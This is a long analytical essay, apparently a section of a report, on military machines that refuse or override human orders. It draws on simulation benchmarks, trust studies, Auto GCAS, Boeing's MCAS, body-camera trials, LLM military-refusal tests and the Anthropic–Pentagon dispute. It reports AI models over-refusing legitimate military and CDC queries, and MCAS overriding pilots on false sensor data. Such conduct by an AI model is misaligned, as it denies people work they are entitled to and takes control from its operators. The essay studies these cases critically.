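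The difference between obeying and refusing is large, but every instruction in the scenarios was clearly unsafe, so no refusal could be a mistake. No robot gave a bare "no" either, so the ratings can't show how much of the trust depended on the explanation. For a squad, the ratings support the narrow point that people can respect a machine for refusing an obviously bad instruction. They also weakly support the idea that a robot that won't fire should offer something else, such as smoke. But the readers of these scenarios did not give the instructions themselves, and no one in the scenarios died because the robot refused.

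In the simulation, a robot receives a series of commands from a simulated partner. It gets an imprecise estimate of each command's risk, along with numbers for the partner's trust and mood. It can then do one of seven things:

- comply
- refuse without giving a reason
- refuse and explain
- refuse, explain and express concern
- refuse, explain and offer an alternative
- ask for clarification
- propose an alternative without refusing.

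Kuzmenko and Shvai compared four versions of a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. The standard version has no safety mechanism, and a second version adds a memory of earlier steps. The "masked" version cannot comply when the risk is high. Training penalises the "Lagrangian" version for exceeding a set limit on safety violations. The researchers trained all four with four types of simulated partner, then tested them with three unfamiliar types and added disturbances, such as less accurate estimates of risk.

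| Version | Harmful compliance, familiar partners | Refusals per episode | Trust (0–1) | Harmful compliance, stress test | Refusals per episode | Trust (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% | 14.2 | 0.94 | 9.9% | 27.9 | 0.46 |
| With memory | 1.9% | 16.6 | 0.97 | 11.4% | 25.5 | 0.56 |
| Masked | 1.3% | 15.6 | 0.99 | 8.3% | 31.2 | 0.58 |
| Lagrangian | 1.5% | 16.9 | 0.97 | 8.9% | 30.1 | 0.46 |

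Harmful compliance is the share of risky commands that the robot obeyed with harmful results. According to the abstract, masking eliminates unsafe compliance, but the masked version still caused harm on 1.3% of risky commands with familiar partners and on 8.3% in the stress test. In unfamiliar conditions, every version caused more harm and refused far more often, and trust fell to about half. An army that tests a robot on a training ground and then sends it to an unfamiliar city should expect something similar.

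Kuzmenko and Shvai also removed features one at a time. Removing the options to ask for clarification or propose an alternative hurt performance most. With familiar partners, a score that combines missed refusals and false ones (1 is perfect) fell from 0.81 to 0.46, and harmful compliance rose from 1.7% to 5%. This supports giving a robot more choices than obeying and refusing, although the researchers had to assume how people respond to clarifying questions and proposed alternatives because the survey hadn't included them.

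The results on trust are much less useful for the dispute about squads, because of how the simulation calculates it. In simplified notation, the partner's trust after each step is:

*new trust* = (1 − λ) × *old trust* + *a* × *safe* − *b* × *violation* + *c* × *explanation*

Here λ is the rate at which trust fades, and *safe*, *violation* and *explanation* are each 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The researchers used the survey to set the sizes of *a*, *b* and *c*. An explained refusal therefore adds to trust by definition, and the formula subtracts nothing when the robot refuses a harmless command. In one test, the standard version refused about 19 times per episode, and the benchmark counted only 78% of those refusals as justified. Trust still stood at 0.98, despite about four unjustified refusals per episode. It would probably be lower in a real squad that had wrongly been denied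 covering fire four times.

The simulation also uses the partner's trust and mood to set the threshold for deciding whether a refusal was justified. That may suit a household robot whose owner is upset, but copying it into a weapon would be a mistake, because whether an attack on an apartment building is lawful does not depend on how the squad leader feels.

Training is supposed to discourage both too much and too little trust, with a target of about 0.7. With familiar partners, trust ended above 0.9 for all four versions, so the simulated partners trusted the robot too much by the benchmark's standard. In a real squad, soldiers with that much trust could take the robot's silence as proof that an order is lawful.

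### Trust after a machine makes a mistake

Experiments with real people show how a machine's mistakes affect trust, though the machines in them gave advice or raised alarms rather than refusing orders. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable versions, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. That explanation increased their trust even when it was unwarranted.

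If a robot refuses an order because it mistook moving curtains for people, explaining to the squad how its radar makes that error may preserve their trust. But the explanation could also persuade them to keep relying on a robot that is wrong too often. If the army wants soldiers' trust to match the robot's performance, it would also have to tell them how often the robot is wrong.

How people respond also depends on the kind of mistake the machine makes. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley compared warning systems that raised false alarms with systems that missed real problems. Misses mainly made people less willing to rely on the system when it was silent. False alarms did that too, and made people less responsive when the alarm sounded.

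A false refusal is a kind of false alarm. If soldiers react to it as people react to other false alarms, leaders will override correct refusals out of habit, as in the invented example of 1,000 orders, and will also stop feeling reassured when the robot raises no objection.

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at Georgia Tech. One of the researchers, Alan Wagner, had worked with Arkin on the responsibility advisor. A robot guided 26 participants, one at a time, to a meeting room, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, though they could have left by the door they had used to come in.

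So people who have just watched a machine fail may still follow it in what they take to be an emergency. If soldiers did the same, a squad might accept a mistaken refusal too readily, for example by abandoning an attack it needed to make. This is nearly the opposite of the danger critics of refusal describe. But unlike these participants, soldiers have a leader to follow and drills for emergencies, and following a robot to an exit is easier than accepting that it won't shoot at someone who is shooting at you.

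None of these studies measured whether people trusted one another less after a machine refused or reported, the harm that Lin and colleagues feared. An army could measure this in training exercises lasting several weeks by randomly assigning each squad a robot that obeys, one that refuses some orders, or one that refuses and reports. Researchers would record how often soldiers helped each other and measure task and social cohesion before and after. The army would need many squads, because members of the same squad influence each other's answers. Twenty-four squads of nine would involve 216 soldiers but give only eight independent cases for each type of robot.

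## Machines in service that override, refuse or record

Air forces, airlines, police and military staffs already use machines that take control from people, record them or refuse their requests, often with lives at stake.

No armed force has publicly described a weapon in service that refuses orders because they are unlawful. A secret one could exist, though a government with one would have good reason to advertise it. Some weapons hold fire for other reasons. Locks on American nuclear weapons stop anyone from arming them without the right code. After a soldier squeezes the trigger, SMASH, an Israeli rifle sight, delays the shot until it calculates that the bullet will hit. Brimstone, a British missile, can search an area for armoured vehicles and destroy itself if it finds none. These devices check who is giving the order or whether the shot will succeed, so they would not stop a soldier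 with the right code or good aim from committing a crime.

### A fighter that takes over from its pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, stops American fighter pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. This can happen when they lose their bearings, fixate on a target or pass out in a tight turn. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of them.

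According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system combines satellite positioning with digital terrain maps. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery at that moment. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

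The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the first pilot it saved was making a steep strafing attack when it took over "at the very last possible second". Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes another case, in which an allied trainee had lost consciousness. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. Some of these pilots might have pulled up in time without help, but the unconscious trainee could not have.

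Engineers worried a good deal that the system would take over unnecessarily. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. The design paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. If the system takes control needlessly in the middle of an attack, the pilot may miss the target or fly into enemy fire. If this happens often, pilots will switch the system off and lose its protection.

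A system can be very good at preventing crashes and still take over far too often. One version for small civilian aircraft had a protection rate of 98.5% in tests, but engineers ran it on recorded data from more than 8,000 ordinary flights and found that it would have taken over needlessly on more than 30% of them. The Air Force's testers put the F-16 system through about 1,600 automatic recoveries before it entered service. Test pilots trusted it partly because it rarely activated without need and recovered the aircraft much as they would have.

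Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied how Auto-GCAS was developed and credited its success partly to the close fit between the cultures of the engineers and the test pilots. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots in the first year of a longer study. The pilots generally trusted the system, in part because they knew it had saved lives. They also didn't think an activation harmed a pilot's reputation.

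That last finding is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that a refusal would undercut a squad leader, but Auto GCAS differs from a refusing robot in three ways. A pilot who blacks out has done nothing shameful, whereas a robot that calls an order unlawful implies that the leader was about to commit a crime. Auto GCAS almost always does what the pilot would want, while a robot that refused an order to attack would usually be going against the officer's intent. Auto GCAS also relies on the distance to the ground, which can be measured, while deciding whether civilian harm is excessive takes judgment.

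The engineers' priorities are more useful to someone designing a robot that refuses. Arkin's team suggested a machine that could err only on the side of not firing. Auto GCAS errs on the side of leaving the pilot in control, even though it will fail to prevent some crashes. Such crashes are as rare as unlawful orders in a disciplined army, so the earlier calculation of false refusals applies here too. A robot built on the same principle as Auto GCAS would refuse only clearly criminal orders and obey doubtful ones, which is roughly what the law requires of soldiers.

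### False data in the Boeing 737 MAX

Grimal and Pollard compare machine refusal to an anti-stall system that "innocuously overrides human error". Such a system can also override a human who has made no error, as happened in the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and placed them further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

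On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and the pilots kept pulling it back up until they lost control. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people.

The pilots could override MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed did this and landed safely. But Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the crew of Flight 610 did not know what was pushing the nose down. The Ethiopian pilots knew about MCAS and cut the power, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

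The US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) criticised Boeing for assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. An override that seems adequate in the design can therefore fail because people don't have time to use it. Arkin's responsibility advisor, which requires a checklist and two signatures, would be much slower than a cockpit switch.

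The comparison fits a squad under fire better than a planned attack that can wait, because soldiers whose robot has mistaken curtains for people may have only seconds to correct it. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the danger arises, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. A robot could likewise check its radar against a second kind of sensor, and should not refuse again on the same evidence after two people have overridden it.

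### Helmet cameras and the "Marine A" case

Neither aircraft system reports its user to a military lawyer. Helmet and body cameras are a closer comparison for the effects of being recorded.

On 15 September 2011, in Helmand, Afghanistan, Sergeant Alexander Blackman of the Royal Marines shot dead a badly wounded Taliban fighter whom his patrol had disarmed. Another marine's helmet camera recorded the shooting. It also recorded Blackman admitting that he had just broken the Geneva Convention and telling the others to keep quiet. Nobody on the patrol reported him. Civilian police found the video about a year later on a marine's laptop. In 2013 a court martial convicted Blackman, then known publicly as Marine A, of murder. An appeal court reduced this to manslaughter in 2017 because he had a mental disorder at the time of the shooting.

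Before the shooting, the marines moved the wounded man out of view of a surveillance camera that headquarters could watch, but they killed him in front of a comrade's camera. Like the Australian helmet-camera footage, this suggests that a recording deters soldiers only if they expect outsiders to see it. But soldiers whose robot reported to lawyers might also learn to move prisoners out of its view before harming them.

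The video did not divide the patrol, since its members kept it secret until the police found it. Many marines and members of the public later campaigned for Blackman. One case can't show whether cameras deter crimes, because a killing that a camera prevented would never have reached a court.

### Trials of police body cameras

Police forces, unlike armies, have tested body-worn cameras in controlled trials. Barak Ariel, William Farrar and Alex Sutherland randomly assigned 988 police shifts in Rialto, California, to have cameras or not. In *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force and Citizens' Complaints Against the Police* (2015), they report that officers used force about twice as often on shifts without cameras.

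A much larger trial did not repeat this result. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock studied 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, for *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2019) and found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. Washington's officers may already have been more restrained than Rialto's, or more used to people filming them with phones. Either way, the evidence gives only uneven support to Arkin's hope that an impartial observer would reduce violations.

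One reason for the mixed results may be that officers can often choose when to record. Ariel and colleagues compared several trials in *Increases in Police Use of Force in the Presence of Body-Worn Cameras Are Driven by Officer Discretion* (2016). Force fell by 37% where officers followed the instruction to record every encounter, but rose by 71% where they decided for themselves when to switch the camera on. A robot that recorded automatically would be more like the officers who recorded every encounter, unless its squad found a way to stop it recording.

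These trials measured how officers treated the public, not whether partners trusted each other less, so they leave the informer objection largely untested. Ian Adams and Sharon Mastracci come a little closer to testing it in *Police Body-Worn Cameras: Effects on Officers' Burnout and Perceived Organizational Support* (2019), a survey of 271 officers. Those with cameras reported more burnout and felt less supported by their departments. If soldiers reacted the same way, the robot might harm their trust in headquarters more than their trust in one another. But the survey can't establish that the cameras caused the difference, and police officers depend on their partners for survival less often than soldiers in combat do.

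### Language models that decline military requests

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, are the only machines in military use that clearly refuse instructions. American agencies have used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Developers train many of these models to decline dangerous requests from the public, and the models may then decline similar requests from a soldier. The rules behind these refusals come from a company's safety policy rather than the laws of war.

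Two tests published in 2026 gave very different impressions of how often it happens.

| | FitzGerald and colleagues | Johns and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 221 realistic queries written by US Army veterans | 519 multiple-choice questions on the laws of war, rules of engagement and military ethics |
| How they chose it | Queries that models seemed likely to refuse | Rules from official documents, with violent wording removed |
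| Refusal rate | 25.8% to 98.2%, depending on the model | 1.7% at most |

The first test, reported in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), covered 31 public models. Among the better-known ones, Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45% of the queries, Gemini 3 Flash 55% and GPT 5.2 95%. The veterans looked for queries that models were likely to refuse, so these figures don't show how often a soldier would meet a refusal in everyday work. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if armies distrust civilian ones. Companies have since replaced several of the tested models.

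In the second test, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), models rarely refused, but their refusals tended to concern high-consequence matters, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they must treat detainees. Ordinary military terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some of these refusals. A model that reacts to such words would presumably let through an unlawful order in milder language.

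Both teams counted every refusal as a failure, because every question was supposed to be legitimate. Neither measured how many unlawful instructions a model would catch, though the accuracy scores in *ARMOR 2025* give some indication. The best models averaged about 95% across question categories and the worst about 81%, and even strong models scored lower on the treatment of detainees. A model that gets one in twenty legal questions wrong on a written test would be a poor judge of an attack, where the facts are also in doubt.

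Some developers supply government users with separate versions that refuse less, while EdgeRunner altered its own military model to suppress refusals. The change raised the share of the 221 queries the model answered from 3% to 69.5%, but lowered its scores on other military tasks by an average of 2%. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that closed military models should eventually refuse nothing. That is reasonable when a medic asks about blast injuries or an analyst studies how terrorists operate. But in a model that passes orders to weapons, it would remove correct refusals along with false ones, and the loss would show up on their benchmark only as an improvement.

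### When the supplier refuses

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the contract dispute that led the government to blacklist Anthropic in February 2026. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on how the military could use its Claude models and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Anthropic's leaders that his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave them three days to agree.

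Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the company was not second-guessing military operations. Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. When the company still refused, he designated it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from defence contracts. An appeals court traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal to "contractually authorize" the two uses, in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

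A contractual limit binds the people who sign it but does not control the machine. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the military. The company could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. An officer who broke the agreement would have faced a contract dispute, but the robot would not have held its fire. The supplier also refused a whole class of uses months in advance, whereas Arkin's governor would evaluate each attack separately.

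One claim in the case resembles a dispute over overrides. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, declared that Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. In Arkin's design, two people on the military side sign the override. If Michael's account is right, an exception would have needed a company employee's approval. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits, but an army would understandably object to waiting for a company's approval by phone.

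Real refusals by Claude came up in the case. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version refused to answer some questions from researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The California court gave the episode little weight. It ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

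A federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reached the opposite result on 25 September under a different law, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority accepted Claude's refusals at one agency as evidence. The majority also thought it reasonable to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government did not have to show that the developer meant harm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October and that the case was still open in November.

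### Who decides what a machine may decline

The buyer currently has most of the power. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the appeals court majority wrote that the president and the defense secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". A supplier can still choose what it trains a model to refuse, but if the ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a model because it might refuse at a bad moment. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements for classified work with xAI, Google and six other companies.

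Supporters of the Pentagon approve of this. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Seventeen former national security officials disagree in a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argue that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get it excluded. Both arguments have merit. An unelected company is an odd choice to act as a check on an army, but suppliers who have watched this case will hesitate to build refusal into anything they sell.

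The "any lawful use" clause does not in itself forbid machines that refuse unlawful orders, because a robot that refused only those orders would still allow every lawful use. But real robots make mistakes, and each false refusal would deny the military a lawful use it had paid for. The clause also leaves open who decides what is lawful. In The Conversation's *Anthropic–Pentagon Dispute*, Emmanuelle Vaast of McGill University notes that the clause lets the government do whatever it considers legal, and that both laws and their interpretation can change.

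### Rules on human judgement

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It also requires a weapon to break off an attack, or request more instructions from its operator, if it cannot stay within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. This is the closest American policy comes to machine refusal, but it protects the commander's intention, so it doesn't require the weapon to stop if the commander intends a crime.

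Human Rights Watch reports that Hegseth's January memo "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement. A strategy memo does not necessarily amend a directive, so it is unclear whether the requirement still applies.

NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they don't require the system to be able to refuse or override human orders. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British officials were considering in June whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were debating similar changes. One British official argued that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop."

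Semafor also reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators. A drone that has been cut off can't receive an override, so nobody can correct it in time if it wrongly holds fire, and only its own rules can stop it from attacking a farmer it has targeted by mistake.
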